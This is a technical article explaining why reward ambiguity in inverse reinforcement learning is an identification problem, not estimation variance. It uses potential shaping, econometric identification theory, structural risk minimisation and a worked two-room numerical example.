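# Why reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is not estimation variance

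## Inverse reinforcement learning, bias and variance, and what data can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with observed behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover an optimal controller's cost function by watching it work, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the machine-learning version in 2000. Economists study almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, where the data might be workers' choices between job offers or physicians' choices between treatments.

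Whether an inferred reward is good enough depends on its purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses. An engineer who only wants a machine to copy a demonstrator can accept any reward that yields the right behaviour. If the goal is to understand the demonstrator's preferences, a wrong reward is a failure even when it produces the right behaviour.

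### Environments, rewards and policies

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate reward of the same size. The environment does not include the reward function r(s,a).

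A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Demonstrations record the states, actions and next states that an agent produced by following its policy, but contain no rewards. To infer a reward from demonstrations, an IRL method needs a reward class (the set of reward functions it may choose from) and a behavioural model (an assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour).

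The simplest behavioural model is exact optimality, under which the agent always takes an action with the highest long-run value. Under this model, an observer can infer little about the reward from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. An exactly optimal agent also tends to use a single action in each state, so an observer learns which action is best but not by how much.

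Much of the literature therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Three equations define it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here E averages over the next state s', drawn from the transition probabilities for s and a. Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and continuing the same way afterwards. V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the Q values in state s. It is at least as large as the largest of them and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. If a state has two actions whose Q values differ by 1, the agent takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. A more general version divides Q by a temperature, set to 1 in the equations above, before taking the exponential. High temperatures make the choice closer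 to uniform, and as the temperature approaches zero the agent's behaviour approaches exact optimality.

Machine-learning researchers and economists derived this rule from different assumptions. In machine learning, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. In economics, the agent maximises exactly, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitably scaled shocks the two accounts give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour. An observer therefore cannot tell which account is true from records of states and actions, however long they are.

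### Potential shaping and equivalence classes

The same thing happens to the reward. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')]

This change is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, and it leaves the soft-optimal policy exactly as it was. The proof takes a few lines. Try Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) as the solution for the new reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, it comes out of the logarithm, and V'(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Substituting into the equation for Q gives

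r'(s,a) + γE[V'(s')] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] + γE[V(s')] + γE[Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

The right-hand side is Q'(s,a), so the guess solves the equations for r'. Because γ is less than 1, it is their only bounded solution. The policy depends only on Q' − V', and Φ cancels in that difference, so π' = π.

At each step, shaping adds Φ(s) for the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted Φ of the next state. Over a long run these terms cancel in pairs and leave only Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

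The converse also holds: in a given environment, two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy must differ by shaping. To see why, take logarithms in the policy equation and solve for the reward:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

Suppose r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy, with value functions V₁ and V₂. Subtracting the equation for r₂ from the equation for r₁ cancels the policy term and leaves a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Cao and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that for every policy with positive probabilities and every choice of V, exactly one reward yields both, so the policy places no restriction on V.

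Economists had published essentially the same result two decades earlier. Using a two-period model of choice, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that the analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks, and present and future preferences for one reference action before observed choice probabilities determine the payoffs of all the other actions. Different assumptions about these yield different payoffs that fit the same data equally well. Kang restates the result in terms of shaping, taking the discount factor and shock distribution as known.

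All the rewards that produce the same behaviour in a given environment, under a given behavioural model, form an equivalence class. Cao and colleagues work out its size by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n numbers remain free, one for each state. In an environment with 50 states and 4 actions, a complete and error-free description of the policy fixes 150 of the reward's 200 dimensions and leaves 50 open. One of the 50 is harmless, since a constant Φ adds the same amount to every reward. The other 49 change how rewards compare with one another.

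Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach the same conclusion for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Their equivalence classes are larger because one can also move reward between possible next states without changing its average. They stress that the ambiguity is harmless when every reward in the class leads to the same outcome in the intended application. Computing a policy for the same environment is one such application.

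Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is different, because the shaping term contains the transition probabilities. Two rewards that are equivalent under one set of transitions will generally imply different behaviour under another. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, according to which past behaviour is an unsafe guide to how people will act once a policy changes their circumstances. Forecasting the new behaviour requires knowing their underlying preferences.

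### Bias, variance and noise in ordinary regression

Anyone with a background in statistics has a ready-made way to think about the choice of a reward class, and it comes from regression. Suppose an outcome Y equals f(x), an unknown function of some input x, plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². An analyst draws a sample of n observations and fits a function f̂ from some class. Now imagine many analysts, each with a fresh sample of the same size. Averaged over their samples and over the noise in a new outcome, the squared prediction error at x splits into three parts:

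E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

The noise σ² remains even if f is known exactly. The squared bias measures how far the average fit is from f. The variance measures how much the fit "bounces around" from one training set to the next. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) takes that phrase from an earlier definition.

The size of the class affects bias and variance in opposite directions. If the analyst builds f̂ as a weighted sum of k simple curves, a small k leaves a large bias because the sum cannot follow a complicated f. Increasing k reduces the bias but raises the variance, because the analyst must estimate more weights from the same n observations. For example, if the squared bias is 1/k² and the variance is k/n, their sum is smallest when k is the cube root of 2n.

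| Observations n | Curves k | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.2001 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.01002 |
| 500,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

The larger class is a bad mistake at 500 observations but the right choice at 500,000, where an analyst who stays with ten curves has an error of about 0.01 that more data will hardly reduce. The best class grows with the sample because more data reduce the variance that a larger class adds. Statisticians derive such growth rates for real estimators. *Efficient estimation of parameters in marginals in semiparametric multivariate models* (2024) approximates the joint behaviour of m variables, and the best order of its approximation grows as the sample size to the power 2/(m + 4), which for two variables is again a cube root.

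A closely related split is defined in terms of the function class. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), von Luxburg and Schölkopf divide a method's excess error into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error, also called class error, is the gap between the best function in the class and the best function of any kind, and it arises when the class leaves out the truth. Estimation error is the gap between the function the method picked and the best one in the class. Many textbooks treat this split and the bias-variance split as the same, but Brown and Ali (2024) show in *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation* that they differ in detail.

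The bias-variance trade-off is a tendency with exceptions. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) found experimentally that bias and variance can both fall as neural networks grow wider. Such exceptions concern whether and how fast variance rises with the size of the class. They don't contradict the assumption behind the table, which is that more observations will shrink any error a larger class introduces.

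### Inference and identification

Econometricians call the cases in which that assumption fails identification problems. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed dividing the study of estimation into statistical inference, which deals with the errors that arise because a sample is finite, and identification, which deals with what would remain uncertain even if the sample were infinite. To separate the two, he supposed "a hypothetical knowledge of the probability distribution of the observations", which no finite sample can give, and asked which features of the world could still be in doubt.

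Charles Manski, the economist who did most to develop the modern theory, uses missing survey answers as a simple example. Suppose a survey asks a random sample of households whether they are in debt, 80 per cent answer, and half of those say yes. The share of all households in debt is then 0.8 × 0.5 plus 0.2 × q, where q is the unknown share among households that did not answer. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the true figure lies between 40 and 60 per cent. A survey a thousand times larger would locate the ends of that interval more precisely, but the interval would remain 20 points wide because about a fifth of households would still not answer. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes such a quantity as partially identified, meaning that the data and the assumptions narrow it to a set smaller than the full range but larger than a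 single point.

More of the same data therefore cannot resolve an identification problem. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) says that only stronger assumptions or different kinds of data can help. In the survey, an analyst could assume that the households that did not answer resemble those that did, which gives exactly 50 per cent. The analyst could instead send interviewers to the households that did not answer. The assumption requires no new data, but it may be false. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions lose credibility as the assumptions behind them grow stronger.

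Koopmans's thought experiment applies directly to IRL. Infinitely many demonstrations would reveal the policy, at least in every state that the agent keeps visiting. Cao and colleagues estimate the probability of an action in a state as the share of visits to that state in which the agent took the action. If the agent took one of two actions in 730 of 1,000 visits, the estimate is 0.73 with a standard error of about 0.014, and after 100,000 visits the standard error would be about 0.0014. A probability of 0.73 implies a gap of about 1 between the two actions' Q values, and with enough visits the estimate of that gap also becomes as precise as we like.

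But Q adds immediate reward to the value of what comes later. A gap of 1 in favor of the preferred action may come from higher immediate reward, higher later value, or any mixture of the two. More visits make the estimate of the gap more precise, but they don't determine how much of it comes from each source. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe the reward as ambiguous "even in the infinite-data limit", and econometricians have long considered the point settled for their own version of the model.

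IRL therefore has two kinds of spread. Estimation variance is the spread of an estimate across repeated finite samples of demonstrations. Reward ambiguity is the spread of the rewards in the class that still fit when the number of demonstrations is infinite. Either can be large while the other is small. For example, a method might always return the reward with the smallest numbers among those that fit. Given enough demonstrations, it will return almost the same reward every time, so its variance will be close to zero, but that reward may still be far from the true one. The low variance comes from the method's rule for selecting among rewards that fit equally well, and the demonstrations cannot be used to check whether that rule selects the true reward.

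Manski's two remedies have counterparts in IRL. A researcher can assume more about the reward or collect demonstrations from a second environment. They can also report the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, without choosing one.

Choosing a smaller reward class is itself a strong assumption, and here the analogy with regression weakens. With 50 states, the class of rewards that depend only on the state has 50 dimensions, and Kang gives a condition on the transition probabilities under which the policy determines such a reward up to an added constant. This class may well be too small, since an action can carry its own penalty. Letting the reward depend on the action as well removes that source of error, but with 4 actions it raises the number of dimensions to 200 and admits every reward that shaping can produce. A statistician used to regression would accept the larger class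 once there were enough demonstrations to fit it. Whether that is sound depends on whether the error added by the larger class shrinks as demonstrations accumulate or would remain even with infinitely many.

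## Choosing a reward class by structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, is a standard statistical procedure for deciding how large a class of functions a sample can support. The analyst takes a sequence of classes, usually each containing the one before, and finds the function in each that best fits the sample. The analyst then adds to each function's loss on the sample a penalty that grows with the size of its class, and keeps the function with the smallest total. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, prove a guarantee for this kind of procedure. The expected loss of the chosen function exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a small term plus the smallest sum of approximation error and expected penalty among the classes. The analyst need not know beforehand which class achieves that sum.

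A good penalty measures how easily a class fits noise. Rademacher complexity is one such measure. Take m data points z₁, …, zₘ and give each a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F is

R̂(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ]

where E averages over the random signs. (The exact definition has a supremum in place of the maximum.) The signs are pure noise, so a class scores highly only if it is flexible enough to match noise. A class with a single function scores 0, because the signs cancel on average. The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 scores 1, because one of them matches any pattern of signs. A class with just two functions, one equal to 1 everywhere and the other to −1, scores about 0.8/√m, which is 0.08 for 100 points and 0.008 for 10,000. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural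 Risk Minimization*, proposes a penalty of this type for classification and gives the intuition behind it: a class is too large if it can still separate the positive examples from the negative ones after someone has assigned the labels at random.

### A penalty for reward classes

*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) applies structural risk minimisation to IRL. Most IRL methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numerical descriptions of the state and action, and estimate only the weights, so someone has to choose the features first. This choice involves the same trade-off between bias and variance as in ordinary regression. With too few features, the true reward may lie outside the reward class. With too many, Qu and colleagues argue, the method needs more demonstrations and far more computation.

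Qu and colleagues measure how well a candidate reward fits the expert's behaviour using a method from Pirotta and Restelli's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (2016). Suppose the expert's policy has adjustable parameters θ, and let J(θ, r) be the expected discounted total of reward r under that policy. If the policy is optimal for r, no small change in θ can raise J, so the policy gradient (the vector of slopes of J with respect to each parameter) is zero. A large gradient means the expert could have earned more of r by adjusting its policy slightly, which is evidence against r as an explanation of its behaviour. The measure takes little compute because it does not require solving a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate.

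Each demonstrated trajectory gives an estimate of the gradient:

ĝ(r) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Σₖ₌ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ r(sₖ,aₖ)

The first factor is the direction of change in θ that would make the action at time t more likely. The second is the discounted reward that followed the action. If the expert is optimal for r, the products of the two factors cancel on average. The empirical risk of r is the average size of ĝ(r) over the M trajectories.

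The penalty follows from the fact that ĝ is a weighted sum of rewards along the trajectory. Qu and colleagues show that the complexity of the risk cannot exceed a corresponding weighted sum of the complexities of the reward class. For a reward built from q features, they bound the complexity of the class by

(B/√M) · (Φ₁ + … + Φ_q)

where B limits the size of the weights and Φₚ limits the size of feature p in the data. Every extra feature adds to the penalty, and four times as many trajectories halve it. The method picks the class and reward with the smallest sum of empirical risk and twice the penalty. With high probability, the true risk of that reward is no larger than the best available sum of true risk and four times the penalty, plus a further term that also falls as 1/√M.

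### The experiment

Qu and colleagues test the method on linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action. The reward is minus a weighted sum of the squared state and action, so the controller should bring the state to zero while keeping its actions small. The best action is a fixed multiple of the state. The horizon is 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.9. When they supply the correct features and estimate only the weights, the error in the weights falls as the number of trajectories grows.

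They then let the method choose among five nested classes:

| Class | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | State and action |
| 2 | Class 1 plus second-order terms in the state |
| 3 | Class 2 plus second-order terms in the action |
| 4 | Class 3 plus third-order terms in the state |
| 5 | Class 4 plus third-order terms in the action |

With M = 1,000 trajectories and 50 repetitions, the average empirical risk fell up to class 3 and hardly changed after that, while the penalty kept rising. Their sum was lowest at class 3, the smallest class that contains the true reward. Single runs usually chose class 3 but occasionally chose class 1 or 2. The method therefore has support from this test as well as a proof.

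### What a small policy gradient implies

In regression, a bound on the risk also bounds the fitted function's distance from the true one, because the expected squared error is the noise variance plus the average squared distance between the two functions. In the gradient-based version, however, the expected gradient is zero for every reward that makes the expert's policy a stationary point, where small changes in θ have no first-order effect on J. The theorem therefore limits how badly the chosen reward explains the behaviour, but not its distance from the true reward.

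The simplest case is a constant reward, whose gradient is zero for any expert. One such reward is the all-zero reward, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls trivial. Reversing the sign of the true reward also leaves the gradient at zero, although it makes the expert's policy the worst choice instead of the best. The risk formula averages the sizes of single-trajectory gradients, which noise keeps above zero even for the true reward. But when Qu and colleagues discuss ambiguity, they treat zero risk as a zero expected gradient, which all of these rewards have.

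They notice one ambiguity, the scale of the reward. A zero gradient stays zero when every weight is multiplied by the same positive number. To remove this ambiguity, they require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which also excludes the all-zero reward.

The reward weights can sometimes be determined uniquely. Suppose the next state in a one-dimensional system is s + a, the discount factor is 0.9, the expert always plays a = −0.5s, and the reward has the form −(qs² + ρa²). The gradient is zero only if q/ρ is about 0.61. Since the weights also sum to 1, q must be about 0.38 and ρ about 0.62. The error in the weights can therefore shrink with more trajectories when the only features are squares.

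Class 3, however, also includes the state and the action themselves, and that is enough to let potential shaping in. Take Φ(s) = ps for any number p. Shaping adds

ps − 0.9p(s + a) = 0.1ps − 0.9pa

to the reward, and both terms are features in class 3. Every value of p gives another reward for which the expert's policy is just as good as before, apart from a negligible remainder at step 50. The constraint on the weights excludes these rewards only by accident. Here the two new weights have opposite signs, so one of them is negative. If the analyst had recorded the same action with the opposite sign, the two weights would have had the same sign, and rewards with p on one side of zero would have passed. When p has size 9, the linear terms carry 90 per cent of the total weight and the squares, which are the whole of the true reward, carry 10 per cent. A million trajectories would reveal no more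 about p than a thousand.

Pirotta and Restelli already knew of problems like this. They list constant and duplicated features among the causes and recommend deleting them beforehand. They consider the problem more serious when the reward has more features than the policy has parameters, because the gradient then supplies too few equations. They write that the constraint on the weights is then not enough, and the analyst needs another criterion for choosing a reward.

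In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli count the free dimensions of the reward in a finite environment. Even a policy model with a separate parameter for every state and action leaves at least one free dimension per state, in line with Cao and colleagues' count. Smaller policy models leave more. In the environment with 50 states and 4 actions, a model with ten parameters leaves at least 190 of the 200 dimensions free. A richer policy model therefore narrows the set of rewards, down to a limit, whereas more trajectories only make the equations more precise. Metelli and colleagues also point out that a zero gradient can occur at a minimum or a saddle point. They discard those cases and select the reward that most heavily penalises departures from the expert's parameters, a selection rule that cannot be tested against the demonstrations.

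### A penalty that vanishes

Because the penalty falls as 1/√M, the choice of class depends on the amount of data. Qu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since their method chooses a simple class when there are few trajectories and can choose a more complex one as the number grows. Suppose moving from one class to the next improves the fit by 0.01 and adds 1/√M to the penalty. With 1,000 trajectories, the extra penalty is about 0.032, so the method stays with the smaller class. Beyond 10,000 trajectories, the extra penalty is below 0.01, so the method moves to the larger one. With enough data, any lasting improvement in fit, however small, outweighs the extra penalty.

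The penalty never reaches zero, so the method still chooses the smaller of two classes that fit equally well, and chooses a richer class only if it fits better. In the experiment, classes 4 and 5 added nothing to the fit. A short list of features is unlikely to capture human or animal behaviour so completely. If each new set of features captures a little more of it, the method will end up choosing the richest class available.

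This would be harmless in regression, but in IRL the set of rewards that fit exactly can grow but never shrink as the method moves up the sequence, because each class contains the smaller ones. Rademacher complexity does not detect this growth. It measures how well a class can fit the noise in M trajectories, which declines with M, whereas equivalent rewards fit the expert's behaviour equally well even without noise. Their spread is therefore the same at a thousand trajectories as at a million, but the penalty that kept out the richer class is about 32 times smaller at a million.

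Stopping at a small class also does not mean that the class is right, since it may leave out the true reward and still contain an equivalent one. The experiment could not expose this problem because the smallest class that fitted was also the smallest that contained the true reward.

An analyst could instead keep a preference for simple rewards permanently. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that induce a given policy and uses sparsity and low rank to choose among them. Unlike Qu and colleagues' penalty, this preference need not fade as demonstrations accumulate, so it can still pick out a reward when the policy is fully known. But it relies on the true reward being simple.

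### Imitation in the same environment

The method has a good defence when users only want to imitate the expert, because they do not need the true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) describes an algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that provably performs almost as well as the expert, with no guarantee of recovering the expert's reward. For a robot that only has to repeat a task in the same environment, the main statistical danger is overfitting to a few trajectories, which the penalty is designed to prevent.

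For this purpose, the gradient-based risk is the right target and the method is sound if two conditions hold. First, the classes must exclude degenerate rewards such as a constant, which would give the robot no reason to prefer the expert's policy. None of the five classes in the experiment has a constant feature. Second, the resulting gradient must be small. Pirotta and Restelli warn that otherwise the best policy for the recovered reward can differ arbitrarily from the expert's.

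But Qu and colleagues recommend IRL over direct copying partly because a learned reward lets a machine imitate the expert when the environment changes. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a weaker motor halves the effect of each action, so that the next state is s + 0.5a. Shaping with Φ(s) = ps would now add 0.1ps − 0.45pa, but the reward learned in the old environment contains 0.1ps − 0.9pa. The difference, −0.45pa, does not cancel over time, so it gives the machine an incentive the expert never had to push in one direction.

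### The effective horizon

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same trade-off to the discount factor. They find that IRL often imitates an expert better when it assumes a lower discount factor, and so a shorter planning horizon, than the expert's own. For rewards that give each state a single action with the highest immediate reward, they prove that the set of policies that can be optimal never shrinks as the discount factor rises. A lower factor thus gives a simpler policy class, which leaves less room for overfitting.

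The main theorem bounds how much value is lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's, measured under the true reward and discount factor. One term of the bound grows with the number of candidate policies, and the other with the gap between the assumed and true discount factors. An intermediate assumed discount factor should therefore do best.

They tested this with two IRL algorithms on four tasks, including grid worlds of 100 and 225 squares, with a true discount factor of 0.99. For each task they generated ten environments and tried 20 discount factors, learning from 80 per cent of the demonstrations and validating on the rest. They scored each learned policy by counting the states in which it chose a different action from the expert. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both algorithms and for every amount of data.

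The first term of Xu and colleagues' bound, which they call "reward function estimation error", is the distance from the true reward to the nearest reward in the estimated feasible set, the set of all rewards that make the estimated expert policy optimal for some discount factor. A small error means that the set contains a reward close to the true one, but the algorithm may return a different one. With no demonstrations, every reward would be feasible and the error would be zero. A small error therefore doesn't provide the guarantee missing from Qu and colleagues' theorem. The value loss and the count of wrong actions both concern imitation under unchanged transitions.

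One result from Xu and colleagues shows that the count of wrong actions can reveal little about the reward. With plentiful demonstrations, the algorithm based on linear programming made few errors even at very low discount factors. They attribute this to its ability to match the expert's actions state by state. In the grid worlds, the true reward is on a few goal squares, and the expert crosses the grid to reach them. An agent with a discount factor near zero hardly values a distant goal, so a reward function that reproduces the same route has to reward each step almost immediately.

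## A two-room example with numbers

A building with two rooms, A and B, is enough to show which errors in an inferred reward shrink with more data. Each room has two buttons. In either room, button a takes the agent to A and button b takes it to B, so pressing b in B keeps the agent there. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent follows the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1. An observer watches the agent press buttons and knows everything about the building except the reward.

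### Two rewards, one policy

Suppose the true reward, R1, pays 1 for every step spent in B and nothing for a step in A. Because the buttons do the same thing in both rooms, the agent's prospects after the current step are the same in A as in B. The two rooms therefore differ in value only by the immediate payment, and V(B) − V(A) = 1. Pressing b instead of a puts the agent in B instead of A one step later, so in either room

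Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) = 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)) = 0.9.

This gap is the log-odds of pressing b, the logarithm of P(b)/P(a). Log-odds of 0.9 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or 0.711.

A second reward, R2, gives 0.9 for each press of b, in either room, and nothing for being in a particular room. The two rooms now have equal value, so where a button leads doesn't matter. The reward for pressing b makes it better than a by 0.9, so the agent again presses b with probability 0.711 and behaves identically to an agent that values being in B.

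Potential shaping turns one reward into the other. Take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −1, and add Φ(s) − 0.9Φ(s') to R1, where s' is the next room:

| Room and button | R1 | Shaping term | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, b | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, a | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B, b | 1 | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.9 |

Setting Φ(B) to −c, for any number c, produces a line of rewards. The reward at position c gives 1 − c for each step in B and 0.9c for each press of b. R1 is at c = 0 and R2 is at c = 1. The reward halfway between them gives 0.5 for each step in B and 0.45 for each press of b. The log-odds are 0.9(1 − c) + 0.9c, which is 0.9 for every c. The line also extends below c = 0 and above c = 1. At c = −5, the agent receives 6 for each step in B and loses 4.5 for each press of b, and it still presses b 71.1 per cent of the time.

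### Unidentified directions in four classes

An unidentified direction is a change to the reward that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Moving along the line from R1 towards R2 is one such direction, and adding the same constant to every reward is another. Whether a method has to deal with them depends on its reward class.

| Reward class | Parameters | Identified | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
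| One value for room B, with A fixed at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A value for each room | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A value for each room and button | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A value for each room, button and next room | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The demonstrations contain at most two facts about the reward, the log-odds of b in room A and in room B. In the room-and-button class, those two numbers leave two of the four parameters undetermined, the constant and c. This matches Cao and colleagues' count of one free number per state.

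If the reward may depend only on the room, the only ambiguity left is an added constant. Shaping by a Φ that differs between the rooms would make the reward depend on the button, which this class forbids. Skalse and colleagues point out that restricting what a reward may depend on can only reduce ambiguity. They add that a reward that depends on state and action allows every possible shaping term when transitions are deterministic, as they are here, because the state and action determine the next state.

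The largest class has four more unidentified directions, one for each combination of room and button, because only one of the two next rooms can occur in each case. No demonstration will contain a press of b that leads to A, for example, so the reward for such a move can be anything. Together with the constant and c, this makes six directions, and a theorem of Skalse and Abate rules out any others. The rewards for impossible moves don't matter here, but they would if someone rewired the buttons.

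Demonstrations can rule out the smaller classes of reward. A reward that depends only on the room implies the same log-odds between the buttons in A and B, since each button leads to the same place from both. If the agent pressed b 71 per cent of the time in A but 60 per cent in B, the observer could reject every reward of this kind. Cao and colleagues give a general test, a system of equations relating the log-probabilities of actions to the values of the states they lead to. A reward that depends only on the state can explain the policy if and only if the system has a solution. But R2 also produces equal log-odds in the two rooms, so the policy passes the test even when the agent cares only about the button.

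### Errors at 100 presses, 10,000 presses and without limit

In the smallest class, the reward function has one unknown, θ, which is the reward for a step in B, and the log-odds of b are 0.9θ. To estimate θ, the observer converts the share of b presses into log-odds and divides by 0.9. With n presses the standard error is about 2.45/√n, so it falls from 0.245 at 100 presses to 0.0245 at 10,000. This error is ordinary estimation variance, and if R1 is the true reward, the estimate converges to R1.

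If R2 is the true reward, the estimate still converges to R1, with the same standard error. The observer would report a reward of 1.00 ± 0.02 for being in B, even though the agent's true reward doesn't depend on which room it is in.

We measure how far apart two rewards are by subtracting from each its average over the four room-button pairs, then summing the squared differences. We subtract the averages because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change any choice. For R1 and R2, the differences are −0.05, −0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, and their squares sum to 1.81. With unlimited data, the smallest class therefore has a squared error of 0 if R1 is true and 1.81 if R2 is true.

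The room-and-button class contains both rewards, so it has no class error in either case, but it needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. A common rule takes the reward with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared values. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that each equivalence class contains exactly one such reward, even if the sum weights some entries more than others. In the two rooms, it is the reward at c = 0.55 after subtracting its average. Its squared distance is 0.55 from R1 and 0.36 from R2.

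The next table gives approximate expected squared errors, including the part due to finite samples.

| Presses | Smallest class, R1 true | Smallest class, R2 true | Room and button, R1 true | Room and button, R2 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.87 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The contribution from sampling is about 6/n in the smallest class and 10.7/n in the room-and-button class, so, as in ordinary regression, the larger class has more variance and the difference disappears as n grows. But in the regression example with ten or a hundred curves, the smaller class was better at 500 observations and the larger one at 500,000. Here, which class is better depends on which reward is true and doesn't change with sample size.

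With unlimited data, both classes predict a 0.711 chance of b in each room, so they score the same on any new sequence of presses. The observer therefore cannot choose between them by testing them on held-out demonstrations. Structural risk minimisation would break the tie by choosing the smaller class, whether R1 or R2 was true.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object to squared distance as a measure of error because two rewards can be far apart by this measure and still rank every policy in the same order. They propose a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards agree on that ranking, so the distance between R1 and R2 is zero. That is the right result for someone who wants good behaviour in this building. But their distances depend on the transition probabilities, and they recommend using those of the environment where the reward will be applied. Squared distance suits a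 different purpose, finding out whether the agent values the room or the button.

### Ambiguity as bias and as variance

A statistician might reply that the bias-variance decomposition is an identity and must cover this case too. For any method that returns an estimate r̂ of a true reward r,

E‖r̂ − r‖² = ‖E[r̂] − r‖² + E‖r̂ − E[r̂]‖²

where the double bars stand for the square root of a sum of squares. Nothing in the algebra requires the data to identify r. The reply is correct, and every number in the table of errors is a sum of squared bias and variance. However, the identity contains no promise that bias falls as the class grows or that variance falls as the sample grows. Those are properties of problems in which the data eventually single out the best function in the class.

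A fixed selection rule turns ambiguity into bias. With unlimited data, the smallest-norm rule returns the reward at c = 0.55 every time, so all of its error is bias. If R1 is true, switching from the smallest class to the room-and-button class raises the squared bias from 0 to 0.55, although both classes contain the truth. If R2 is true, the same switch lowers the squared bias from 1.81 to 0.36.

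Choosing at random among the rewards that fit turns part of the ambiguity into variance. Suppose the method finds the line of rewards that fit and then tosses a coin to return either R1 or R2. Its average answer lies at c = 0.5, so the squared bias is about 0.45 whichever reward is true, and the variance is also about 0.45. This variance comes from the coin toss rather than from sampling, so it is as large after a million presses as after a hundred.

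Researchers have used or proposed rules that select very different points on the line. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the state values so that the reward depends as little as possible on the action, which selects R1 in the two-room example. They also observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly treat the long-run value as the same in every state, as if the agent considered only the next reward, which selects R2.

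| Selection rule | c | Squared error if R1 is true | Squared error if R2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least dependence on the button | 0 | 0 | 1.81 |
| Smallest norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Equal value in both rooms | 1 | 1.81 | 0 |
| Coin toss between R1 and R2 | 0 or 1 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Preferring sparse rewards doesn't help choose between R1 and R2, because each has two non-zero values out of four and no other reward that fits has fewer.

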